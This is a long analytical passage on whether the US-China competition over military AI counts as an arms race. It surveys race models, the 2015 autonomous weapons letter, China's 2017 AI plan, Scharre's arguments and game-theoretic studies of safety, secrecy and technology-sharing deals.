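Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams, building trust between nations and groups, and steering research towards methods in which taking risks brings little advantage. They also saw a case for keeping capabilities secret in some races, though they noted that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

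### What the model leaves out

Each team decides only once, so the model leaves out most of what states do in a long rivalry, such as learning from near-accidents, threatening to retaliate and negotiating treaties. It also leaves out the repeated game, in which two states restrain themselves because each fears the other would accelerate later. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that real teams might reach the equilibrium through many small cuts in safety, each responding to the last, but they calculated only the end point. They listed other possible refinements, such as levels of enmity that vary between teams and uncertain estimates of capability.

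The model also gives every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes a disaster hurts all teams equally. That may be reasonable for an AI that escapes human control, but a faulty autonomous weapon would more often hurt the army that fielded it, which gives that army an extra reason to test it. Armies also gain little by being first with a weapon that does not work, whereas precautions in the model only slow a team down. The model assumes a single winner, although rival armies often field similar weapons within a few years of each other. It suits a race to one decisive invention much better than the gradual spread of AI through armed forces.

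Other writers nevertheless soon applied the model to states. In an essay on international cooperation, the Center on Long-Term Risk cited it as showing that arms races encourage risk-taking, and considered a race between the United States and China a reasonable possibility. The Center called building AI "the ultimate arms race", assuming that whoever built the first AI could take over the world.

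### Two warnings from researchers

A much larger audience heard about an AI arms race in July 2015, when the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter on autonomous weapons at a conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by then, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against such weapons, counted 3,037 by the following January.

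The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) concerns weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. This definition includes an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description, but excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The signatories thought such weapons were feasible within years. They wrote that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with developing them. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no costly or scarce materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would eventually get them. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

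The signatories were mostly worried about weapons that work well and spread, whereas Armstrong and colleagues had worried about AI that fails because its builders hurried. The signatories' argument that low cost would help these weapons spread is plausible, but low cost also makes a ban harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for a uranium enrichment plant, but a cheap drone with new software has no comparable sign for them to find. Low cost does not make a race inevitable, however. The signatories themselves pointed to the successful prohibition of chemical and biological weapons, which many states could have afforded.

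Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, replied that the race was already well under way, because AI research had long been closely linked to defence. He also thought a ban on autonomous weapons would miss some of the riskiest military uses of AI, in which the AI does not itself select or attack targets. Geist wanted AI researchers to develop a security culture, monitor new weapons technology and take part in "Track II" diplomacy, informal talks between people who do not represent their governments, which could help make later arms control agreements possible.

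Geist's point about the limits of a ban is strong. His evidence for a race is weaker, because decades of military funding for AI research would not be enough to meet Wallace's definition.

The two warnings left open whether states could avoid a race if they wanted to. The Future of Life Institute (2017) interviewed researchers about this, and the computer scientist Bart Selman agreed that states should avoid a race but said that whether they could "may be a much harder question".

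### China's plan and the American response

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI with targets for three dates. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), one of the plan's opening claims is "AI has become a new focus of international competition."

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
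| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Most of the plan is about civilian uses, from farming and hospitals to courts and care for the elderly. One of its six main tasks is to integrate military and civilian AI, so that discoveries pass between the two sectors and support command decisions, military simulations and defence equipment. The State Council also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it called for laws and ethical norms on AI.

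In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), the plan's translators warned against reading it mainly as a military document. Creemers described it as a wish list with many purposes, only one of which was military modernisation. Triolo and Webster thought the Ministry of Science and Technology was behind it, and that the ministry was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. Growth with domestic causes like this would not count as an arms race under Wallace's definition. But Kania, in the same analysis, thought China's leaders did see AI as central to international competition, and expected the army to use civilian advances to prepare for "intelligentized" warfare.

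In September 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "rule the world". The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a briefing for the US Congress, opens with his remark and China's AI plan. Some analysts quoted in it spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957.

The American military had already begun to use AI by then. Project Maven, which started three months before China published its plan, used image recognition to search drone footage from Iraq and Syria for hostile activity. It ran at 10 sites at first, and the Pentagon planned to expand it to 30 by mid-2018. In January 2018 the National Defense Strategy identified AI as one of the key technologies for national security (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The Pentagon also set up a Joint Artificial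 Intelligence Center to spread AI through the armed forces. It released its first AI strategy, dated 2018, in February 2019 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019). In the published summary, the Department of Defense (2019) warned that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatened to erode American advantages, and that the United States had to adopt AI to keep its position. It also promised to share its safety procedures to encourage other nations to use AI responsibly.

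This sequence shows signs of action and reaction. The Congressional Research Service thought that China pursued military AI in large part because it had observed American plans and feared falling a generation behind. But both countries were also responding to the AI boom that larger datasets, better machine learning and faster computers had set off from about 2010.

### What people believed by 2018, and on what evidence

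By 2018 most analysts expected AI to change warfare at least gradually, and many officials thought the United States had to compete with China for the advantage. They disagreed about whether a race had begun. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* quotes Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official who wanted more spending on AI, as saying that there might be an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it".

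The fear that racing would make armed forces careless rested on theory and prediction. Some experts told the Congressional Research Service that China's wish to be first might leave it with less safe military AI. Jason Matheny, who directed the research agency of the US intelligence community, thought China's push might bring a big win or a big failure. Neither prediction came with an example of an army cutting its testing of AI because of a rival. What was known about military habits suggested too much caution instead. Some analysts worried more about the American military's aversion to risk than about its adversaries' speed, and thought Chinese commanders might also be reluctant to trust decisions made by AI.

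The Congressional Research Service appears to have misreported a basic figure about China's AI plan. It wrote that the plan involved over $150 billion in government funding by 2030. That figure seems to come from the plan's target for the size of the core AI industry, which was 1 trillion yuan, then worth about $150 billion.

American spending was not much clearer. The Pentagon's unclassified investment in AI was just over $600 million in the 2016 fiscal year, while American technology companies invested $20 billion to $30 billion in 2016. The data firm Govini, which also counted big data and cloud computing, put the Pentagon's spending at $7.4 billion at about the same time, up from $5.6 billion five years earlier. That is growth of about 6% a year before adjusting for inflation, well below the 10% that Wallace associated with arms races. But his threshold was for military spending as a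 whole, and nobody could calculate a reliable growth rate for AI alone, because the Pentagon's budget had no separate line for it.

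## The dispute over the term AI arms race, 2018 to 2021

While reliable spending figures were missing, researchers also studied how people talked about the competition. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. They thought talk of a race partly reflected real changes, since industry research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and states such as China had announced that they wanted to lead the world in AI. They warned that racing could tempt developers to neglect safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They also looked for alternatives to the race description that would encourage collaboration.

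Heather Roff, also at Cambridge, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that the term "arms race" was both inaccurate and harmful. *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin, 2019) quotes Roff's argument that states are competing in research, adoption and deployment across whole economies as well as in war, which is "not really an arms race". Roff feared that describing all of this in military terms would lead to policies that escalate rivalry and make war more likely. For instance, a government that sees every foreign AI laboratory as an arms factory might cut off the scientific contacts that could correct that view.

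Some people who rejected the term still considered the competition serious. Chris Demchak, a scholar of cyberspace whom Mecklin also quotes, saw a possibly much faster version of an existing contest between the United States and a rising China rather than a new arms race, and found that more worrying. Elsa Kania, writing in Defense One (2018), accepted that military competition was real but thought the phrase too narrow, because AI could also threaten security by destroying jobs and widening inequality. In Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race*, the futurist Amy Webb objected that the phrase brings the Cuban Missile Crisis to mind, when the larger conflict would probably be economic. Peter Asaro pointed to the term's vagueness in the title of his law journal article, *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* (2019).

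### Those who saw an arms race

Others had no such doubts. Lori Esposito Murray of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in late 2018 that the United States was "indisputably in an AI arms race" with China and Russia. Her main concern in *Pairing AI and nukes will lead to our autonomous doomsday* was the part AI might play in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Klare (2018) also wrote of an arms race in *Alexa, Send Nukes* and shared this concern. Will Roper, the US Air Force's chief weapons buyer, warned in 2020 of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

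These writers seem to have used the term in its everyday sense, for rivals that hurry to develop the same technology because they fear each other. In that sense, it reasonably described the United States and China, whose official plans referred to foreign competition. *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*, a United Nations workshop report from August 2019, also treated an arms race between states as a serious possibility. The participants worried about it more than about individuals misusing AI. They noted that past arms races had led governments to spend a great deal of money badly, and that a race can start a spiral of insecurity.

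*Mainframes*, a 2020 study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, measured how common such language was. It searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for passages that described AI as a competition. It then classified each passage by its purpose: to explain the state of the world, to urge a change, or to criticise the competition frame.

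The number of articles describing AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015, two years before China published its AI plan. Most used this language to explain rather than to urge change. The Americans who most often used it to urge change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense, all of which might benefit from higher spending or looser rules. But CSET counted any kind of competition, including companies trying to hire the same engineers, so its figures don't measure how many people believed in an arms race between states.

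### Scharre's argument from spending

The fullest case against the term is Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Scharre, a scholar at CNAS, argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and that its civilian uses would matter more for national power in the long run. His evidence came from the industrial revolution, when output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 but grew by only 7% in Russia. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62% in 1900, while China's fell from about a third to 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. States may therefore be in a technology race that has large consequences for military power without being in an arms race.

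Scharre then applied Wallace's definition and found that the United States and China arguably met its conditions on comparable capabilities and interdependent policies, but not the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private investment was much larger, but Scharre pointed out that most of it did not go into weapons, so including it would weaken the case for calling this an *arms* race.

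The $5 billion figure depends on what counts as AI. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute put a Pentagon request for AI and autonomy at $12 billion to $15 billion. But even $15 billion would have been about 2% of the 2020 budget, so Scharre's conclusion does not depend on the exact figure.

More seriously, AI was too small a part of total military spending to affect the result of Wallace's test. Suppose the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending every year from 2020 while the rest of its budget grew by a normal 4.5%.

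| Years of doubling | AI spending | Growth of the whole budget that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | 5.2% |
| 2 | $20 billion | 5.8% |
| 3 | $40 billion | 7.0% |
| 4 | $80 billion | 9.1% |
| 5 | $160 billion | 12.9% |

Total growth would not have passed Wallace's 10% threshold until the fifth year, when AI spending was 32 times its original level. Software is also cheap to copy, so an army could put a new targeting program into thousands of drones without much change in its budget. Some scholars count forces instead of money, which works for battleships and warheads, but Scharre noted that AI systems are hard to count.

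Applying the growth test to AI spending alone would create the opposite problem of finding arms races too easily. Nearly every new military technology starts with a tiny budget that grows quickly, so nearly every one would meet the test in its early years. Wallace set a high threshold to separate arms races from ordinary modernisation.

Scharre's figure is good evidence that AI was not yet a heavy burden on the defence budget. A burden of that kind is one of the main harms of a traditional arms race. But the figure covers only one country in one year, and judging whether rivals were speeding up their AI programmes in response to each other would require several years of figures for AI from both countries.

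The dispute continued after his article. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) cast doubt on claims of races in space, cyber and hypersonic weapons as well as AI. Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) still argued that the contest with China is not a race.

Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, which does not require rapid growth in spending. He described two ways in which the dilemma could leave every state worse off even if none spent much. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) later developed a similar explanation of the competition, based on how hard it is to tell a rival's military AI from its civilian AI.

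### Competition in speed

Scharre thought that, given the limits of AI in 2021, humans and machines made the best decisions together. But machines alone were faster, and in combat a fast decision may beat a better one that comes too late. He quoted Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, who had asked in 2016 what the United States should do if its competitors let machines decide and the machines could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

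The process would work as follows:

1. One state removes human approval from some combat decisions so that its forces can react faster.
2. Its rival, whose officers still approve each action, now expects to lose engagements, and removes human approval too.
3. The two sides are again about equally fast, so neither has gained an advantage, but both have less control over their forces.
4. Either side can regain the advantage by automating more, and the process repeats.

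Armed forces already let machines defend ships, bases and vehicles against rockets and missiles, because humans would react too slowly. Scharre saw a danger in extending this to much wider areas of war. Fighting could then escalate before political leaders understood what was happening, and they might be unable to stop it in time. Some Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions, and some Americans call much the same thing "hyperwar".

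Scharre drew a comparison with financial markets, where firms compete to trade within milliseconds. Their programs have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices plunge or jump within minutes, as American share prices did on 6 May 2010. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when a price moves too fast. No regulator can impose a pause on two armies, so the states would have to agree on one.

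The comparison shows that automated systems can interact in ways none of their owners intended. War would be worse in that a missile strike cannot be undone the way an exchange can cancel mistaken trades. However, armies need fuel, ammunition and time to move, which would impose some limits. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre expected the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyberwarfare, which has no such physical limits and already moves at machine speed.

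Scharre conceded that this competition resembles an arms race in the biological sense, in which predators and prey evolve to outrun each other and neither gains a lasting advantage. His disagreement with those who saw an arms race was therefore partly about words. He shared many of their fears, but thought that budgets would not reveal the danger.

### The V-22 and the race to the bottom on safety

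Scharre's other mechanism was a race to the bottom on safety. Armed forces normally have strong reasons to want reliable equipment, but they accept accidents as part of their work. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the services. Commanders who fear that a rival will field AI first may accept more risk than usual and shorten testing.

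His main example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. One, in April 2000, killed 19. Its cause was vortex ring state, a loss of lift that can occur when a rotor aircraft descends quickly at low forward speed. The V-22 has a rotor at the end of each wing, and if only one loses lift, the aircraft can roll over and dive. Scharre wrote that schedule pressure had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of this hazard.

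The figures come from the General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, but its account differs slightly. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), the 103 test conditions covered the aircraft's flying qualities more generally, including vortex ring state. Managers cut them to 49 to save money and time, and pilots flew only 33. The 16 they skipped were at low speeds and heavy weights. The programme also proposed replacing some flights with simulation, although the simulator did not reproduce the loss of control. The Navy's testers found that the pilots' manual did not warn clearly enough of the danger, partly because testing was incomplete.

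The V-22 case is good evidence that an armed force will cut safety tests under pressure, and that people can die as a result. But the pressure came from budgets and deadlines, and GAO did not mention a foreign rival. It found that across American weapons programmes, a failed test could make a project look less attractive and expose it to cuts, so managers had reasons to postpone difficult tests. The V-22's managers were protecting their funding in Washington. Fear of China could plausibly have the same effect on AI testing, but this case does not show whether it would. Scharre's examples of accidents that rivalry may have contributed to, involving self-driving cars and airliners, come from competition between companies.

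The case helps answer the objection that armies are too cautious to rush, since a slow bureaucracy can still hurry the stage where haste is dangerous. Scharre added the example of the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment but went into production before its first test flight.

Testing AI was also harder than testing aircraft. Scientific advisers to the Pentagon warned in 2017 that deep neural networks, the basis of most modern AI, were not yet reliable and that the usual ways of checking software might not suit them. Two years later the RAND Corporation found the Pentagon's AI testing "nowhere close" to ensuring safety. A military that rushed to deploy AI would therefore be skipping tests that were already inadequate.

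The temptation to hurry depends on how long a lead would last, which Michael Horowitz considered in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). If armies can easily adapt commercial AI, it will spread quickly and the first to adopt it will gain little. If military uses are harder to develop, existing powers such as the United States and China could gain more from moving first, and a country that failed to adapt would lose more.

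### Whether talk of a race can do the harm

CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), an earlier article by Scharre, argued that the greatest danger to each country was that belief in a race would lead everyone to rush out unsafe AI, not that the country would fall behind. If he was right, this harm could occur even without an arms race by anyone's definition.

The trust dilemma shows how this could happen. With the payoffs used earlier, a state that thinks its rival is 60% likely to restrain itself has an expected payoff of 2.8 from restraint and 2.6 from acceleration. Suppose that constant talk of an arms race lowers the state's estimate to 40%. The expected payoff is now 2.2 from restraint and 2.4 from acceleration, so the state accelerates, even though its rival has done nothing new. The rival sees this and has good reason to accelerate too, which seems to confirm the talk of a race.

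Race rhetoric would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma. The argument against it therefore assumes that states would prefer mutual restraint if they could trust each other. This assumption is more plausible for testing and human control than for AI as a whole, since commanders want weapons that work and forces that obey them.

There was little evidence that rhetoric had changed what armies did. CSET recorded what people said about AI but did not test whether those statements affected policy. Scharre could point to statements by officials that might alarm a rival, such as Roper's remark that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it". But Roper was trying to hurry a slow bureaucracy, and he also called for using AI safely. Even a link between such talk and careless testing would not prove that the talk caused the carelessness, because officials who believe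 in a race may also talk about it most.

### The steps Scharre proposed

Scharre wanted the United States to make the competition less dangerous without withdrawing from it, beginning with better testing of its own systems and firmer human control over their use. The Pentagon had started on this by the time he wrote. In May 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered a new framework for testing AI, including monitoring while it is in use. A government can take such steps without other states' agreement, and they make its weapons more effective, though they may delay fielding.

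Scharre also wanted states to encourage caution in others. They could explain how they test AI without revealing technical secrets, and they should avoid announcing an "AI arms race". He thought that costly signals, such as spending on safety research and testing facilities, might persuade rivals more than words would. This is sensible, because a government that meant to cut corners would have little reason to pay for test facilities. But it is easier for a rival to see that the facilities exist than to see whether the army waits for their results.

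Finally, he proposed joint declarations, codes of conduct and other measures to build confidence between rivals, but admitted that Russia and China might not take part in good faith. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, expected both countries to test their military AI less rigorously than the United States. It advised American officials to warn them that unsafe systems could escalate a conflict by accident. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre said he thought a complete ban on autonomous weapons was unrealistic, and recommended an equivalent of the stock market's circuit breakers instead.

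## Models of races between unequal and poorly informed states, 2022 to 2024

Scharre wanted rivals to explain how they test military AI while keeping its technical details secret. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier given some theoretical support for secrecy, finding that teams often take fewer precautions when they know each other's capability. But in their model each team decides only once, and the team with the highest score always wins. Robert Trager, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several co-authors changed these assumptions in models where states start unequal, success depends partly on luck, or states can strike bargains.

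### A leader, a laggard and a risky technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, modelled two states competing to gain a decisive advantage from a new technology. Knowledge of the technology has three levels. The leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and in each period each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state at level 3 can deploy the technology without risk and wins at once.

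Until then, each state has these choices in every period:

- It can wait and hope to learn more.
- It can deploy the most powerful version it is able to build, which is also the one it understands least.
- At level 2, it can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

A deployment may win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues. If both states deploy, the more powerful version takes effect first. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, minus its enmity (a number between 0 and 1) if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster. Each state would therefore rather lose than suffer a disaster, but waiting gives its rival time to win or cause a disaster.

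### How safer technology can raise the risk

In these models, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely, because states become willing to deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

One of their charts uses an enmity of 0.3 and a 25% chance of moving up a level in each period. Suppose that the laggard has caught up, so that both states are at level 2. The cautious version wins 45% of the time, causes a disaster 5% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. The powerful version wins 70% of the time and causes a disaster 25% of the time. The model's rules then give state A these expected payoffs:

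| Disaster risk of powerful version: 25% | B deploys cautious version | B deploys powerful version |
|---|---|---|
| **A deploys cautious version** | −0.22 | −0.47 |
| **A deploys powerful version** | −0.26 | −0.37 |

This is a trust dilemma, in which A prefers to be cautious if B is cautious and to use the powerful version if B does. Suppose engineers then reduce the powerful version's disaster risk to 15%, which raises its chance of winning to 80%.

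| Disaster risk of powerful version: 15% | B deploys cautious version | B deploys powerful version |
|---|---|---|
| **A deploys cautious version** | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| **A deploys powerful version** | −0.16 | −0.28 |

The powerful version is now better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Safety research has turned a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, and both states end up with −0.28 instead of −0.22. (They could also wait, but with these numbers waiting is never the best response to anything the other does.)

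The same thing happens when the race begins with one state ahead. These are the risks that it ends in disaster:

| Disaster risk of each state's most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, and use the cautious version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 15% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 16% |
| 6% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 6% |

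Cutting the risk from 25% to 15% lowers the leading state's expected payoff from −0.10 to −0.17 and the lagging state's from −0.27 to −0.41. Even a cut to 6% leaves the overall risk above its starting level.

The 4% figure depends on the states trusting each other enough to be cautious if they are tied. Stafford and colleagues deliberately studied the safest equilibrium when there was more than one. If mistrust led tied states to deploy the powerful version, the overall risk in the first row would be about 10%, still below 16%.

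Safety research can backfire in this model, but once both states are deploying their most powerful versions at every stage, any further safety improvement lowers the overall risk. More hostile states reach that point sooner, so sharing safety methods is more likely to lower the risk between bitter enemies than between moderate rivals. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a modest safety advance until they can offer a large one, or work on making the less powerful versions safer.

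Their military example is fully autonomous weapons. They thought that major powers had held back from fielding such weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident, and that a partial improvement might persuade governments to field them too early. This is plausible, but the effect would probably be less sharp in practice than in the model. The model's states know the exact probability of disaster and choose among very few versions, so a small change in risk can change every state's behaviour at once. The example also keeps the cautious version's risk at 5%, whereas many safety methods would improve both versions and make the powerful one less tempting.

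### When a close race is safer

A race can be more dangerous when one competitor lags than when the competitors are level. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a fair chance of working, the laggard deploys it despite understanding it poorly, since it will probably lose otherwise. Catching up reduces the risk, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak, the laggard waits. In that case, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because it gives the laggard something worth deploying.

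This differs from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams that know each other's capability take the fewest precautions when they are nearly equal. A team far behind has no chance of winning in their model, but in this one it can win if it gets lucky before the leader succeeds.

The main results also hold when an accident harms only the state that caused it, as often happens with faulty weapons. The desire to win can still lead both states to take risks that leave them worse off than mutual caution would. Stafford and colleagues preferred measures to reduce enmity over having other countries help a laggard catch up. Reducing enmity never raised the risk in the equilibria they studied.

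### When states do not know how far ahead their rivals are

States in this model can see each other's level of knowledge, which is unrealistic for secret weapons programmes. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied what happens when states cannot. They applied most of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, including its payoffs, to two states. As before, precautions lower a state's score, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster.

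Their main change was to let the state with the lower score win sometimes. If state A leads by *L* points, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*mL*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score wins for certain, as Armstrong and colleagues had assumed.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting precautions buys a larger increase in the chance of winning. Take two states that know they are equally capable. If one cuts its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4, and winning is worth its safety level times enmity more to it than losing. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by *ε* in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss are equal when

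safety = 2 / (*m* × enmity)

With an enmity of 1, the two states take full precautions if *m* is 2, half precautions if *m* is 4, and almost none if *m* is very large.

Openness about capability can make states more or less careful, depending on what they discover. If they learn that they are far apart, the leader, which is likely to win, can take more precautions. If they learn that they are close, both cut precautions to get ahead. Decisiveness determines which effect is stronger. As *m* falls, close rivals quickly become more careful, because small cuts in precautions no longer win the race. Under secrecy, weak states become careful more slowly, because they cannot tell whether their rival is strong or weak and keep taking risks in the hope that it is weak.

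Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the risk for an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44. Openness was safer than secrecy when *m* was below about 6, and secrecy was safer above that. States that did not know even their own capability were always at least as safe as states that knew only their own, but few governments know that little.

The earlier finding that knowledge of rivals raises the risk therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Under that assumption, a state that knows its rival's capability knows exactly how much safety it must cut to overtake, but this knowledge is worth much less when luck also affects who wins. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise found in a model of superintelligence that certainty about the technology encourages racing. Openness sometimes lowered the risk even in the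 model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the highest score always wins, so the effect of knowledge also depends on other conditions.

How decisive a military AI race is probably depends on the system. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one or is nearly finished. By this reasoning, a race to upgrade target-recognition software would be decisive, but losing it would matter little. The researchers doubt that even bitter rivals would cut many corners over the next fighter jet or tank. A race becomes dangerous when the technology promises a large advantage and both sides think they are about to complete it.

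In another version of the model, the loser's precautions also affect the risk, for example because both states run dangerous tests during the race. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. This version fits military AI better than the original, since rival armies usually both field their systems.

### Trading technology for restraint

The states in these models cannot make deals. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) asked whether a leader could persuade a laggard to stay out of a race by sharing some of its technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities and helps countries run them safely. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and have received help with civilian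 nuclear technology.

The model has a leader that is some number of discoveries ahead of a laggard. In each period, each state decides whether to fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. The states split the benefit of discoveries they both have, and the leader keeps the full benefit of those only it has. Any new discovery may be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, benefits the winner in every later period and harms the loser.

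Stafford and Trager needed many periods because no court can enforce such a deal. If the states met only once, the leader would have no reason to share anything after the laggard had stood aside, and the laggard would foresee this and race. Over many periods, each can punish the other for cheating. Knowledge also accumulates, so the states do not face the same choice every time, as they would in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their deal works as follows:

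1. The laggard does no research.
2. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts research, both race from then on.
4. If the leader reaches transformative AI, it keeps that discovery for itself.

The leader can reach the breakthrough safely, while the laggard receives a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. Both have fewer accidents because only the leader experiments.

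Whether both states want a deal in which the leader shares its discoveries to avoid a race depends on the gap between them. A laggard that is very close would rather take its chance of winning, and a leader that is very far ahead has little to fear from a race and would rather keep its discoveries. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both accept the deal only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. The laggard refuses at a gap of one, and the leader refuses at a gap of three or more.

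Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing the race in this example from 4 to 1, no gap between the two states allowed an agreement, because the leader was no longer worried enough to share its discoveries. If ordinary AI discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without an agreement, and if they are worth a lot, the leader will not share them at any gap. The narrow middle range of gaps that allows agreement appears only between these extremes, when the stakes are high and the breakthrough is probably a long way off.

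Paying the laggard to stay out of the race sometimes works, but it can fail where sharing knowledge succeeds. Payments don't add to the laggard's knowledge, so as the leader advances, the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens until the leader can stop paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing before that point, so the leader will stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier stage until the deal collapses. Sharing prevents this by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

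Stafford and Trager also found that sharing deals can survive some secrecy. Some deals held when the leader could not see whether the laggard was doing research, and others held when the laggard could not see the leader's discoveries. When the leader's discoveries are hidden, the leader shares on a fixed schedule, and the deal may collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing left to share. They tested the two kinds of secrecy separately, but the United States and China would face both at once.

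### How well the nuclear bargain fits

The treaty's history supports part of this account. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without these weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and several of them could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then accepted articles on peaceful nuclear cooperation, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 are thought capable of building them.

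It is less clear how much of this success came from sharing technology. Many countries were also protected by an ally's nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager cite some research finding that civilian nuclear help makes a state more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They also discuss a historian who denies that the United States committed to providing such help when it joined the treaty.

A similar deal over military AI would be harder. The countries that gave up nuclear weapons were mostly not great powers, whereas China or the United States would have to accept second place in a technology that both consider vital. The leader would also need something to share that did not strengthen its rival's army, and a general-purpose technology offers little of that kind. In 2022 the United States instead tightened its limits on semiconductor exports to China. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International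 governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, concluded that non-proliferation is the only multilateral approach to powerful military technologies that has a strong precedent, but that it may work less well for AI. Software is easy to copy, and great powers have never accepted inspections as intrusive as those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out in other countries.

### Historical cases and missing tests

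Emery-Xu, Park and Trager compared their predictions about openness with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race is the most detailed example that Emery-Xu and colleagues give. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this belief made the United States rush. But by 1961 the Americans knew they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 they had built more than 1,000. Fear of being behind therefore cannot explain most of the build-up, which came after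 the Americans learned they were ahead.

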